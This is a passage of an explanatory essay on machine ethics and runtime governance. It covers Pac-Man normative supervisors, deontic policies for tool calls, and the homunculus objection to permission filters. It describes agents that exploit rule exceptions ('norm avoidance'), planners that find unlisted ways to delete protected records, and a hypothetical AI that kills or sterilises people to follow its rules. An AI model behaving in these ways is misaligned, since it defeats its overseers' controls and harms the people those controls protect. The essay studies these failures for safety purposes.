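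Neufeld attributes the remaining violations mainly to Pac-Man getting trapped between two frightened ghosts and having to eat one. In rare cases in the small maze, Pac-Man also collided with a ghost at the moment he ate the power pellet.

The method works with more than one logic program. Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with a different reasoner and added a "vegetarian" rule that protects only the blue ghost. They also had to forbid Pac-Man from standing still where a frightened ghost could run into him, because he could otherwise have eaten the ghost without moving towards it.

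### Moving the norms into training

A planner that doesn't know the rules plans badly, as in Neufeld's example of a car whose route crosses private land. If the supervisor doesn't forbid entry until the car reaches the boundary, the car has to turn back.

Neufeld therefore used the supervisor's verdicts to train the agent. For each action a in a state s, the agent receives a penalty

R_N(s, a) = p if the prover shows that a is forbidden in s, and 0 otherwise

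where p is a negative number. The agent learns to predict two quantities for each action: the future points, Q_game, and the future penalties, Q_norm. One version of the method chooses the action with the highest value of

Q_game + w · Q_norm

where w is a positive weight. Another gives the norms strict priority. It first finds the actions with the best value of Q_norm, and then chooses the one among them with the highest Q_game.

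Neufeld proves that the size of p doesn't affect which policies have the smallest expected total penalty. If p doubles, every policy's total penalty doubles, so their order stays the same. The size of p therefore doesn't matter in the version with strict priority. It does matter in the weighted sum, where doubling p has the same effect as doubling w. The theory guarantees only that some suitable w exists, so the programmer still has to find a weight that is large enough, which is the problem with penalties described earlier.

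The agents trained on 9,000 games in a maze of 15 squares with one ghost, then played 1,000 test games. Both versions of the method produced the same results.

| Agent | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to score | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Trained only to score | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
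| Trained with penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The second row shows how much a filter added after training can hurt performance. The agent had learned a strategy that relied on eating the ghost, and it had no good alternative when the supervisor prevented this. Training with penalties solved that problem, but the agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Adding the supervisor to this training removed all but one of these violations and gave the highest score. Most of the violations must therefore have been avoidable, so the trained agents had not found the minimum-violation policy that the theory describes.

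In the larger maze, strict priority kept Pac-Man at his starting position, where he had no chance of breaking the rule. Forbidding every action with any risk of a violation has the same result. Neufeld therefore reports only the weighted version for this maze. That version reduced ghosts eaten per game from 1.669 to 0.034 without a supervisor, and to 0.021 with one.

Neufeld also tested a rule change by adding an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. In the larger maze, the agent with the supervisor ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent that learned from penalties continued to avoid both colours, because its inputs recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. After Neufeld added separate inputs for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. Changing a rule may therefore require changing a learning agent's inputs as well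 as retraining it.

The penalties can't represent every kind of norm. Suppose the storage agent must make a backup at 23:00, and must warn the administrator if it doesn't. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, the first duty strictly forbids both warning the administrator and doing nothing. This prohibition overrides the second duty, so the agent receives the same penalty whether it warns the administrator or does nothing. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, propose another training method that they say captures contrary-to-duty rules, such as the duty to warn, along with exceptions and deadlines.

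### Agents that avoid the norms

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on this work. The thesis compares a learning agent to Pinocchio, who does whatever brings a reward, and the component that judges the agent's actions to Jiminy Cricket. In its architecture, π-NoCCHIO, several advisers represent stakeholders such as the agent's user, its manufacturer and the police.

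The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can restore it by defeating the first argument. For the storage agent, "the disk is nearly full" could defeat the ban on altering files at 11:00, and "this is only a test server" could restore it. Writing all these arguments by hand would take a long time, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data. Alcaraz tests the architecture in four versions of a simulated taxi world.

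A reward-seeking agent can exploit exceptions to the rules, a behavior Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. Suppose the storage agent earns points for every gigabyte it frees, and the emergency rule lets it delete temporary files at any hour if less than 1 GB of space is left. At 11:00 the disk has 30 GB free. The agent downloads a 30 GB dataset, which alters no existing file, and then deletes 40 GB of temporary files under the emergency rule. Each action is permissible when the agent performs it, but the agent created the emergency itself.

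A rule against ever bringing about an exception would be too strict, because an agent may do so for good reasons. Alcaraz's tests therefore vary three conditions: whether the agent or something else defeated the norm, whether the agent could have reached its goal without breaking any norm, and whether a second goal would have led it to bring about the exception anyway. For example, if a colleague had asked the storage agent to download the dataset, using the emergency rule afterwards would look much less suspicious.

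### Checking tool calls

Agents built on language models raise a more immediate problem, because they can send messages, install software and make payments. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype that decides whether to allow each tool call and each message to another agent before it takes effect, and the language model has no part in that decision.

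The software first reduces the call to a subject, an action and a resource, for example "payments agent, execute payment, transaction 51". It checks any credentials attached to the call and discards those from issuers that aren't trusted under the policy. A logic engine then returns one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit or deny by default. Deny by default applies if no rule permits the action, or if the engine fails or takes too long. The software then either runs the call or returns a message identifying the policy that the call would violate.

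Permitted actions can carry obligations. For example, an agent that installs software may have to notify the company's security chief. A *dispensation* releases an agent from such a duty in particular circumstances. A policy can also specify which of two conflicting rules has priority.

One of their example policies governs a payments agent and has four rules.

- **Prohibition:** the agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
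- **Permission:** the agent may make a payment if it has approval from the treasury authority. This rule has priority over the prohibition.
- **Obligation:** after a payment under this permission, the agent must file a report with the US financial regulator within 15 days.
- **Dispensation:** the agent doesn't have to file the report if the recipient is legally exempt.

Applied exactly as written, these rules have the following results.

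| Payment | Approval | Verdict | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | none | prohibit | – |
| High-value | from an issuer the policy doesn't name | prohibit | – |
| High-value | from the treasury authority | permit | yes |
| High-value, exempt recipient | from the treasury authority | permit | no |
| Ordinary | none | deny by default | – |
| Ordinary | from the treasury authority | permit | yes |

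The second row shows an advantage over a simple check for "approved". The policy specifies whose approval counts, just as Rule 1 does.

The last two rows are probably mistakes. Joshi and colleagues want to restrict high-value payments, but the policy permits no payment without treasury approval, so an agent with only these rules couldn't make even a small payment without it. They also intend the reporting duty to apply only above a legal threshold, but the rule applies it to every approved payment. The policy also requires the agent to file reports without explicitly permitting it to, so an engine that looks only for explicit permissions would deny the filing by default. Standard deontic logic rules this out, because axiom D makes everything obligatory permissible. These errors would be easy to correct, but they appear in a four-rule example that experts wrote to demonstrate the system.

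AgenticRei can also apply a rule to a whole class of things. If a hospital forbids agents to read protected health information, and its database classifies genetic test results as protected health information, the rule applies to those results even though it doesn't name them. To cover a new type of record, the hospital only has to add it to the classification.

In preliminary measurements by Joshi and colleagues, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on a single computer, and the logical query itself took less than one. That is fast enough to check every tool call. They report no test of how many harmful actions the system blocks or how much useful work it prevents. The prototype only simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with a list of trusted issuers instead of verifying a digital signature, so a forged credential that names "treasury authority" as its issuer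 would pass.

The software can prevent a prohibited call from running, but it can't ensure that the agent files a required report, so it records that duty with a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

### Explaining a schedule

A verdict is more useful if people can find out the reason for it. The *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, which uses the policy language AOPL, generates explanations for a program that schedules nurses. The program follows 20 policies. One forbids understaffing a shift, another requires a nurse's weekly days off to be consecutive, and the other 18 express individual nurses' preferences.

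Despite the language of permission, these policies work as penalties. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, and every other violation adds 3. The program searches for the schedule with the lowest total. Leaving one shift a single nurse short adds 6 points, while breaking three preferences adds 9. The program would therefore leave the shift short to satisfy three preferences, although the policy does not permit understaffing. Only a separate, hard constraint prevents it from leaving a shift with no nurses.

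The program explains a decision by forcing the opposite one, making a new schedule and reporting which policies that schedule violates. For example, if someone asks why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off, the program makes a schedule in which she works that day. This schedule violates her preference for having Saturdays off, so the program gives that preference as the reason.

The method was less reliable for a nurse called Howard, who had no preferences. When the program had to give him a particular day shift, it stopped searching for the best schedule after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found, which violated another nurse's preference. Its explanation was that "all possible schedules would violate policies", but this may have been false, because the program hadn't finished searching. A note added only that other schedules might violate different policies.

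Twelve people read the two explanations. Each explanation made sense at once to nine of them. Five wanted more information about Howard's case and three about Zelda's. This suggests that people can follow such explanations, but the survey didn't test whether they could recognise a wrong one.

### A learned governor for a robot arm

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replace most of the written rules with a trained classifier. Their governor is for a robot arm and receives a description of a task in ordinary language. A small language model, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

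R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2v

Here m is the larger of p and 1 − p, and v is the variance of those two numbers. If R is below a fixed limit, the arm performs the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The second term is meant to make the governor stricter when the classifier is uncertain. But R always rises with p, because the first term outweighs any fall in the other two. Any limit on R is therefore equivalent to a limit on p alone, and the extra terms never change how tasks rank by risk. The system's only explicit rule is the comparison of R with the limit.

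The classifier's results on examples that it hadn't seen in training were as follows.

| | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The classifier was right in about 73% of cases, but it missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones (about 33%). During training, its errors became very small on the training examples but grew on new ones, a sign that it was memorising the examples instead of learning a general pattern. It made more misses than false alarms, although the paper describes the governor as a conservative safety filter, which should make more false alarms than misses. The robot experiments used only simulated task descriptions, so they don't show how the governor would perform with a person near the arm.

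### Small worlds and labelled facts

Most of these tests took place in very simple worlds, and the programs received the facts in the terms that the rules used.

| System | Test | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital codes | two robots with one possible action each | the programmers |
| Arkin's governor | prepared combat scenarios | the scenario |
| Consequence engine | small robots, then a grid of 25 squares | a motion-tracking system, then the simulation |
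| Normative supervisor | Pac-Man | a function that labels each game state |
| AgenticRei | example policies on one computer | software that assigns a type to each request |
| Nurse scheduling | one hospital's rota for a month | the programmers |
| Robot-arm governor | written task descriptions | a trained classifier |

Dennis and Fisher (2018) found that the programs in the case studies they surveyed either interpreted evidence with very simple methods or received the information from an "oracle", a source that supplied it in a suitable form. They consider the interpretation of evidence a particularly neglected part of the field.

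Simple worlds are a reasonable place to start because researchers can check every case and count every violation. But they leave out the step of recognising that a rule applies. The supervisor always has correct information about whether a ghost is blue and frightened. The storage agent would have to work out whether an unlabelled spreadsheet contains customer records, and a logic engine given the wrong label would prove the wrong verdict just as quickly. The robot-arm governor is the only system in the table that had to recognise wrongdoing from an ordinary description, and it missed a third of the unacceptable cases.

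## Why rules for machines are hard to write

The programs in the previous section applied existing rules. Writing rules is difficult for five reasons: ordinary words have vague boundaries, lists of forbidden actions have gaps, most norms have unstated exceptions, almost any fact can matter, and somebody has to justify the choice of rules. A theorem prover can't help with any of these problems because it can only apply rules that have already been written.

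### Words with vague boundaries

General words clearly apply to some things and clearly don't apply to others, but their meaning doesn't settle the cases in between. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *open texture*. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly bans cars, but it's unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

Rule 1 protects "customer records". The customer database clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a spreadsheet of 300 addresses that a salesperson exported, or a server error log that contains customers' names. The agent could know everything about the spreadsheet and still not know whether Rule 1 covers it, whereas in the forged approval example it lacked a fact.

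Moral words such as "harm" are even vaguer. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that a machine programmed with moral terms will interpret them either too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably.

A strict interpretation of a rule fixes what its terms mean, so the machine can't interpret them for itself. For example, Kant held that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Cautious programmers could define this as a ban on physically harming anyone who isn't already harming someone else. But then a robot couldn't pull someone off an unsafe bridge if this would bruise them, or use force against a robber who had only threatened violence. The programmers could add exceptions, but Arvan replies that people disagree about which exceptions are right.

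A machine that can interpret its rules flexibly may choose whichever meaning is convenient. People do this too, as when someone who watches an enemy drown claims that he didn't kill anyone and only failed to help. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI has to obey a law against letting humans come to harm. It concludes that humans come to harm because they are free, and tries to enslave them for their own protection. Programmers could rule out that interpretation, but Arvan thinks it would sometimes be correct. He would consider temporarily enslaving everyone morally required if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war that would wipe out humanity.

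The third option is for the machine to learn what moral terms mean from human behaviour. It would probably learn our moral failures too, and Arvan expects a more capable machine to magnify them. He proposes instead that machines settle meanings as he thinks people do, by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another.

A company that only wants a filter can more simply define a customer record as any file that contains a customer's name, address or account number. This covers both the spreadsheet and the error log, but it means getting approval before deleting old logs. The definition only has to protect what the company wants to protect, even if it doesn't match everyone's idea of a customer record. Arvan is right that strict definitions sometimes lead to verdicts that most people would reject, but how much this matters depends on the job. The ban on physical damage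 wouldn't hinder a storage agent, but it would make a surgical robot useless. Definitions also have an open texture, so a good one makes doubtful cases rarer but can't eliminate them. For example, it may be unclear whether a nickname counts as a customer's name.

### Gaps that a planner can find

Jilk discusses a system with the rule "never kill a human". Even if the system can always tell humans from other things, it still needs a model of what killing is. Its programmers might list methods and instruments, such as weapons and poisons. Jilk argues that no such list can be complete, and that an agent that gains reward by killing someone will find a method that isn't on it.

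The company might forbid its storage agent to use the delete command, the erase tool or the formatting tool on customer records. The agent could still free the space by replacing each record with an empty file of the same name, or by setting the retention period for old records to zero days so that the server's clean-up program removes them.

A planner can find these gaps without any ill will, because it ranks plans by how much disk space they free. Once the filter has removed the listed methods, a harmful unlisted method that frees 120 GB ranks above every harmless plan. If one in every 1,000 plans that pass the filter exploits such a gap, and the planner examines k of them at random and picks the best, the chance that it finds at least one gap is 1 − 0.999ᵏ.

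| Plans examined | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The list of forbidden methods is the same in every row. A list that worked for years with a weak planner may therefore fail soon after the company installs a better planner. Real planners usually search where the scores are high rather than at random, and that is where the gaps in the list are.

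The company could describe the forbidden result instead of the methods. For killing, the rule would be "do not be the cause of a human's death". Jilk objects that this only moves the problem to the word "cause", which raises questions about responsibility and risk. Under a common test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. This test covers both the empty files and the change to the retention period. But suppose the agent truthfully reports that the old records take up 120 GB, and the administrator reads the report and deletes them. The records would have survived without the report, so by this test the agent caused their deletion. The test can also miss causes. If two programs delete the same file at the same moment, neither counts as a cause, because the other would have deleted the file anyway.

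A prohibitive closure rule is a better defence, because a gap in the list makes the agent less useful instead of more dangerous. The rule works well for actions with narrow effects, such as compressing an archive, but badly for running scripts or sending messages, because an agent allowed to do these can use them to do almost anything else.

Reducing the planner's incentive to exploit gaps in the rules also helps. In the larger of Neufeld's two Pac-Man mazes, training the agent with penalties roughly halved the violations that got past the supervisor.

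### Whether following rules makes an AI safe

Closing every gap would ensure only that the agent follows its rules. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024) argues that an AI can follow plausible moral rules and still be dangerous. An AI can also be immoral but safe, like an abusive chatbot that only a few researchers can talk to.

His main example starts from a principle many moral philosophers accept: reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than reasons for providing a similar benefit. A short argument leads from this principle to a startling conclusion.

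1. Creating a person causes someone to experience both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains is a way of harming, and causing pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming is impermissible unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. The expected benefits of a person's life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. Creating a person is therefore impermissible.

Most people who reached this conclusion would doubt one of the premises, but D'Alessandro points out that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. Suppose a powerful AI accepts the conclusion and expects people to settle other galaxies with its help, which would create some 10²³ new people. If it takes its duty to be minimising its own future violations, it may decide to kill or disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people who could use it for this. A stricter version of the duty forbids any violation now, even to prevent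 later ones, but the AI might still consider it permissible to sterilise everyone or persuade people to stop having children.

This argument is less worrying for a permission function than for an AI that acts on moral principles directly. The AI in the example tries to prevent births because its rules give it a reason to. A permission function only removes actions and gives the planner no new goals. With the same principle in its rule set, the storage agent might refuse to work for a fertility clinic, but it would have no reason to close the clinic. D'Alessandro expects people to replace an AI that refuses many of their requests, which would be a nuisance but not a catastrophe.

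The danger returns if the rules include duties to prevent things, such as a duty to ensure that nobody causes harm. The agent then has to consider what other people will do and how to stop them. A permission function also can't stop a planner with a dangerous goal from using means that the rules fail to forbid. Persuasion is a likely example because, according to D'Alessandro, it is hard to draw a principled line between manipulation and very skilful rational argument.

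He also doubts that designers can make any moral theory safe just by adding absolute prohibitions. One reason is the problem of small risks, discussed earlier. Another is that an AI may have to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, and a prohibition on both gives no way to rank them.

### Exceptions that nobody states

People who are good at following norms know when not to follow them. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) give the example of a driver at a red light, who should wait, but not forever if the light is broken, and not if a police officer waves traffic through. They call these unstated conditions the "spirit" of a norm.

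A norm taken literally can also be too lenient. Suppose a plate of cookies has a sign that reads "Take One". The person who brought them could let each colleague take one and then carry off the plate with the rest, without technically taking more than one cookie. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped on the ramp between the pavement and the road and blocked a person in a wheelchair from crossing the street. Waiting for the light and keeping a distance from people are sensible rules for a robot, but neither covers the case where the robot is blocking someone's only way through.

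Designers can use defeasible logic to add exceptions as they discover them. For example, a rule could let a car ignore a red light that hasn't changed for five minutes. But some lights stay red that long for a good reason, such as a slow freight train, so this exception needs its own exception. Arnold and Scheutz argue that more detail can make a rule worse. A shop rule that defined the entrance to the nearest inch might be harder to use than a vague one. Exceptions also affect what people expect. If a shop lets one customer skip the queue, others who see this may think they can too.

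Another approach is to record the purpose of each rule. The company probably has Rule 2 so that files don't change while its staff are using them. On a public holiday nobody is at work, so the agent could compress archives at 11:00 without defeating that purpose. A program that reasons about purposes could recognise this exception even if nobody had written it down. But it could justify breaking almost any rule in the same way. On an ordinary Tuesday, it might conclude that nobody was using these archives and so compress them at 11:00.

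A company could reduce this risk by letting the program use a rule's purpose to forbid actions the rule allows, while leaving people to decide whether to permit anything the rule forbids. The program could then forbid taking the whole plate of cookies, but it would have to ask someone before driving through a broken red light. This suits the storage agent, which can usually wait for an answer. It would suit the robot in Pittsburgh less well if its rules forbade moving, because the robot would keep blocking the wheelchair while it waited.

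### Which facts matter

The *frame problem* was originally about how a program can represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. People now also use the name for the broader problem of deciding which facts are relevant. In a 2014 passage that Jilk quotes, Miles Brundage described a version of this problem for military robots. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on whether a building is a church or a hospital, or whether a woman is pregnant. Brundage warned that even people may have no reliable procedure for answering such questions, because every agent has limited knowledge and time to compute.

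Better sensors solve only part of this problem. A robot might be able to recognise every hospital and still not check for one, because its designers didn't realise this could matter.

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, have designers write down which facts matter. Each *context specification* is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where φ is a logical formula that is true in that context and f changes the values or rules the machine uses there. In their example, a smart home gets 1 point for having the lights off. It loses 10 points for poor visibility by day or in the evening, but none at night, when people are asleep. The program turns off a light if the resulting total would be above zero.

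| Context | Points for lights off | Points for visibility | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 0 (there is daylight) | 1 | turn off |
| Evening | 1 | −10 | −9 | leave on |
| Night | 1 | 0 (nobody needs to see) | 1 | turn off |

They built a fuller version that could also switch on a games console or evacuate the house. In each cycle, it reads its inputs, resets to a default set of values, applies the changes for every context that currently holds, and works out which actions are permissible. They tested it with a utilitarian rule and with Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. When the children were noisy and the console would keep them quiet, the utilitarian version switched it on whether their parent wanted to wrap presents or watch television. The Kantian version switched it on only when the parent wanted to wrap presents, because the children benefit from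 the presents.

Dennis and colleagues also used model checking to prove that, with either rule, the system always tries to evacuate the house if it believes there is a fire. The proof covers every combination and sequence of the contexts in the model. This is useful when users can change the system's values, because a failed proof would show them a case in which their changes made it unsafe.

However, their method requires that contexts that can occur together give the same thing the same value. Suppose the designer gives "people can see" a value of 0 at night and 10 during a fire, so that people can find the door. These values conflict during a fire at night, so the designer must change the first context to "night and no fire". A program can detect this conflict because both contexts give visibility a value, but it can't detect a context that nobody has written. If a resident is ill one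 night and needs the light on, the program will apply the ordinary night values and turn it off.

### Who chooses the rules

Dennis and colleagues ask whose ethics a system like theirs contains, who is left out when designers consult people, and when society's values should override the user's. They acknowledge that designers could use the same method to make a machine behave unethically.

A designer might try to avoid choosing norms by having the machine learn them from observing people. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object that facts about what people do don't imply anything about what they ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from people on Twitter, sent racist replies after some of them sent it racist messages. Learning from professional ethicists wouldn't solve the problem, because research has found biases in their moral judgements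 too. Adding the premise that machines ought to share our values would make the inference from people's values to the machine's norms valid, but that premise is itself a norm and needs its own justification.

Their alternative, which builds on earlier work by Hooker and Kim, applies ethical principles to an *action plan*, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. Each principle generates a *test proposition*, a claim about the world that must be true if the plan is ethical. Surveys or machine learning can help establish whether the proposition is true.

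One example is an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner. Let C(a) be "agent a's ambulance can arrive sooner by using its siren and lights" and A(a) be "agent a uses them".

1. The plan is C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), which means that agent a takes C(a) to justify A(a).
2. The *generalisation principle* requires that the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way while the reasons still apply. In symbols, ◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)), where P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that".
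3. For this plan, the test proposition is that it is rational to believe that sirens and lights would still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip.
4. If the evidence shows that most drivers would then ignore them, the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would probably pass, because sirens would stay rare enough for drivers to take them seriously.

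This method uses facts about people's behaviour without treating them as norms. Kim and colleagues also apply a principle of maximising utility to drivers who join a main road without waiting for a gap in the traffic. The same principle can allow this in some countries, where other drivers expect it and make room, but not in others, where it is dangerous because nobody expects it.

Their third principle, respect for autonomy, works less well with uncertain facts. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake would certainly interfere with the pedestrian's plans, so the principle forbids it. The principle permits braking because the driver behind might avoid a crash, which Kim and colleagues consider sufficient even if avoiding one is improbable. Braking is probably the right choice here, but the principle would permit it whether the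 chance of a crash was 1% or 99%.

The method also leaves open who should choose the principles, and Kim and colleagues don't try to defend the three they use.

D'Alessandro argues for modesty about any choice of rules, because we can be confident that an AI is acting morally only if we are confident of four things: that its rules are correct, that the designers succeeded in giving it those rules, that it applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it can't apply them directly. If each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. He therefore puts safety ahead of moral correctness when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction.

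### Comparing the remedies

Suppose the company hasn't defined "customer records", and the storage agent is about to delete the salesperson's spreadsheet of 300 addresses. Four common remedies would handle this case differently.

| Remedy | What happens to the spreadsheet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow domain | The agent can reach only temporary files, so the question doesn't arise | The agent can do less |
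| Rules learned from cases | A classifier compares it with files that people have protected before | It can copy people's mistakes |
| Rules in natural language | A language model reads Rule 1 and decides whether it applies | Its interpretation may vary |
| Asking a human | The data officer decides | It takes time and attention |

A narrow domain reduces the problems of vague words, gaps, exceptions and relevance, because fewer things can happen in it. Jilk, who is sceptical of formal rules for general AI, accepts that they can be useful in narrow and regulated domains. But he argues there is no clear line between restrictions that guarantee good results and restrictions that leave holes. An agent that can write and run its own programs doesn't have a narrow domain, even if its only job is to free disk space.

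A machine that learns from cases doesn't need every rule written in advance. One system that Arvan discusses, GenEth, starts with principles from ethicists, such as staying in lane and preventing imminent harm for a driving assistant, and extends them to new cases. Arnold and Scheutz object that praise and blame alone don't teach a machine why a norm applied in one case but not in another. Kim and colleagues would use learning only to establish facts. A classifier could learn the factual task of detecting names and addresses in the spreadsheet. But whether a file with 300 addresses should count as a customer record depends partly on what the company ought to protect, so facts and norms are hard to separate when a word is vague.

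Rules in natural language are probably the most promising remedy for unstated exceptions. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including plenty about broken traffic lights and why people protect customers' addresses. The company could give a model Rule 1 and the reason for it. However, the model would then have the freedom of interpretation that worries Arvan. It might give a different verdict if someone worded the request differently, or if the spreadsheet contained text written to mislead it.

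Asking a human works well for the spreadsheet, because waiting a day to delete it would do little harm. It becomes less practical as the questions multiply. If the agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and asks about 1% of them, the data officer gets 20 questions. If it asks about 10%, the officer gets 200 and may start approving actions without reading the questions. Turning the answers into new rules, as the GRACE architecture does, should reduce repeated questions.

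The agent also has to recognise when to ask. The spreadsheet is an obvious case, because anyone who opened it would wonder whether Rule 1 applied. But setting the retention period to zero days looks like an ordinary settings change, so the data officer may never hear about it unless the agent has to ask about every action the rules don't mention.

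## The homunculus objection

To block the command that sets the retention period to zero days, a filter has to predict that the command will delete the customer records, but predicting consequences was supposed to be the planner's job. Critics conclude that any component able to judge actions must itself be an intelligent agent. That would make it a *homunculus*, an agent inside an agent, posited to do the work that was to be explained. Philosophers have long distrusted explanations that rely on homunculi.

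### Agents inside agents

The usual example is vision. Suppose someone explains sight by saying that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where an inner viewer looks at it. This doesn't explain sight, because the inner viewer also has to see. It would need another viewer inside it, and so on without end.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) found the same fault in what he called the "intellectualist legend", the theory that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then carrying it out. On this theory, a chef has to recite a recipe inwardly before cooking. Ryle objected that considering a rule is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required first considering a rule intelligently, nobody could ever begin.

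The regress starts in two places. Someone about to rescue a drowning swimmer has to pick out the relevant rule from thousands of others, including recipes and laws of logic. The rescuer then has to apply that rule to a particular swimmer in a particular sea. More rules about choosing and applying rules wouldn't help, because the rescuer would have to choose and apply those too. Ryle compares the rescuer to a soldier, who doesn't become a shrewd general just by endorsing Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

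Daniel Dennett defended homunculi in his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, and in *Competition in the brain* (2008) he still considers that defence basically right. A programmer may divide a system that understands questions into evaluators, rememberers and overseers, as long as each of these divides into less clever parts. The division ends after a finite number of steps, because the simplest parts only do things a machine can do, such as picking the larger of two numbers. By 2008 Dennett no longer pictured the brain's parts as an orderly committee, because he had come to think that neurons compete for energy and influence. Computer components don't compete in this way, so the change doesn't affect his defence of homunculi in software.

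Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, denies that Dennett can reduce the homunculus. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, has a related doubt about any attempt to end Ryle's regress with a mechanism. She argues that once the inner process is purely mechanical, we should wonder whether it is still thinking. That question matters for a theory of the mind, but it matters less for a company that wants its filter to give correct verdicts about its files.

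### The argument against a separate judge

The objection to permission functions concerns assurance instead of explanation. It runs as follows.

1. To judge whether an action is permissible, a component must understand the situation.
2. Understanding the situation takes about as much intelligence as planning.
3. A component with that much intelligence is itself an agent, and somebody has to make sure that it behaves correctly.
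4. Adding the component therefore moves the problem of assurance from the planner to the component, without solving it.

This argument requires only one inner agent. A regress would begin only if the company added a second judge to check the first, and a third to check the second. Dennett's defence therefore doesn't directly answer the argument, because a judge made entirely of simple parts can still give wrong verdicts.

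Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, examine the problem through Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, stories in which "governor modules" restrain partly human machines. One machine wants to kill its owner. Its module prevents the killing but lets the machine ask another machine for help. To block the request, the module would have to understand what the help was for. Another rule requires a machine to stay within 100 metres of a client. The narrator remarks that carrying a dead client around wouldn't satisfy this rule, because even a governor module could recognise the trick.

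Slocombe and Dennis explain that real designers like governors because they can keep the governor simple and predictable while the rest of the system becomes more complex. A simple governor can forbid all killing, but a governor that may allow one killing to save fifty people has to take much more of the situation into account and is harder to verify.

### An inner agent that always outputs "Good"

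Jilk has a different version of the objection. He imagines an agent containing a homunculus that can output only G, meaning that it will choose a good action, or B, meaning that it will choose a bad one. The homunculus complies with its rule set if it always outputs G. Conscientious developers would program it to do that, and they could easily prove that it complies.

The proof guarantees nothing about the whole agent, because the code around the homunculus determines what the agent does. Suppose one component of the storage agent outputs "comply" in every cycle, and another translates "comply" into a command that deletes the customer records. The agent deletes the records even though the first component is provably compliant.

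Jilk's example involves no regress and doesn't require an intelligent judge, since a one-line program would be enough. So it would be a problem even if judging turned out to be much easier than planning. Jilk aims the example at designs that verify a logical decision-maker and leave perception and execution to other software, as many of the symbolic systems described earlier do. He argues that such designs verify intentions and treat the agent's actions as mere consequences.

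A permission function avoids part of this problem. It has to return 0 for every action that R forbids, so a function that always returned 1 would fail its specification. If it also works as a governor, checking each command immediately before it runs, then it checks the same command that the computer will execute. But a proof about the function can still guarantee only that the agent will issue no forbidden command if every command passes through the function and the function receives a correct description of the command and its context.

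### Rules that need interpreting

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a further regress, which is about interpreting the rules. "Do not delete customer records" can have several interpretations. The company could add that replacing a record with an empty file counts as deletion, but then someone has to decide whether a file with only its column headings left is "empty". A third rule could settle this, but it would need interpreting too.

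Ryle asked how anyone could begin to act intelligently if thinking always had to come first. Wittgenstein asked what makes one application of a rule correct and another incorrect. The two questions are closely related, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes both philosophers as trying to find the proper place for rules. For Wittgenstein, interpretations eventually give way to a practice. Once people have learned to respond to a signpost in a certain way, they do so without interpreting it first.

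The series of interpretations also ends in software, because at some point a circuit reacts to a signal, but the reaction can still be wrong. To find out whether a filter applies Rule 1 properly, the company has to compare the filter's verdicts with those of people who know the practice, such as the data officer. Writing more rules can't replace this comparison, which is only as reliable as the agreement among those people.

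### Character instead of a module

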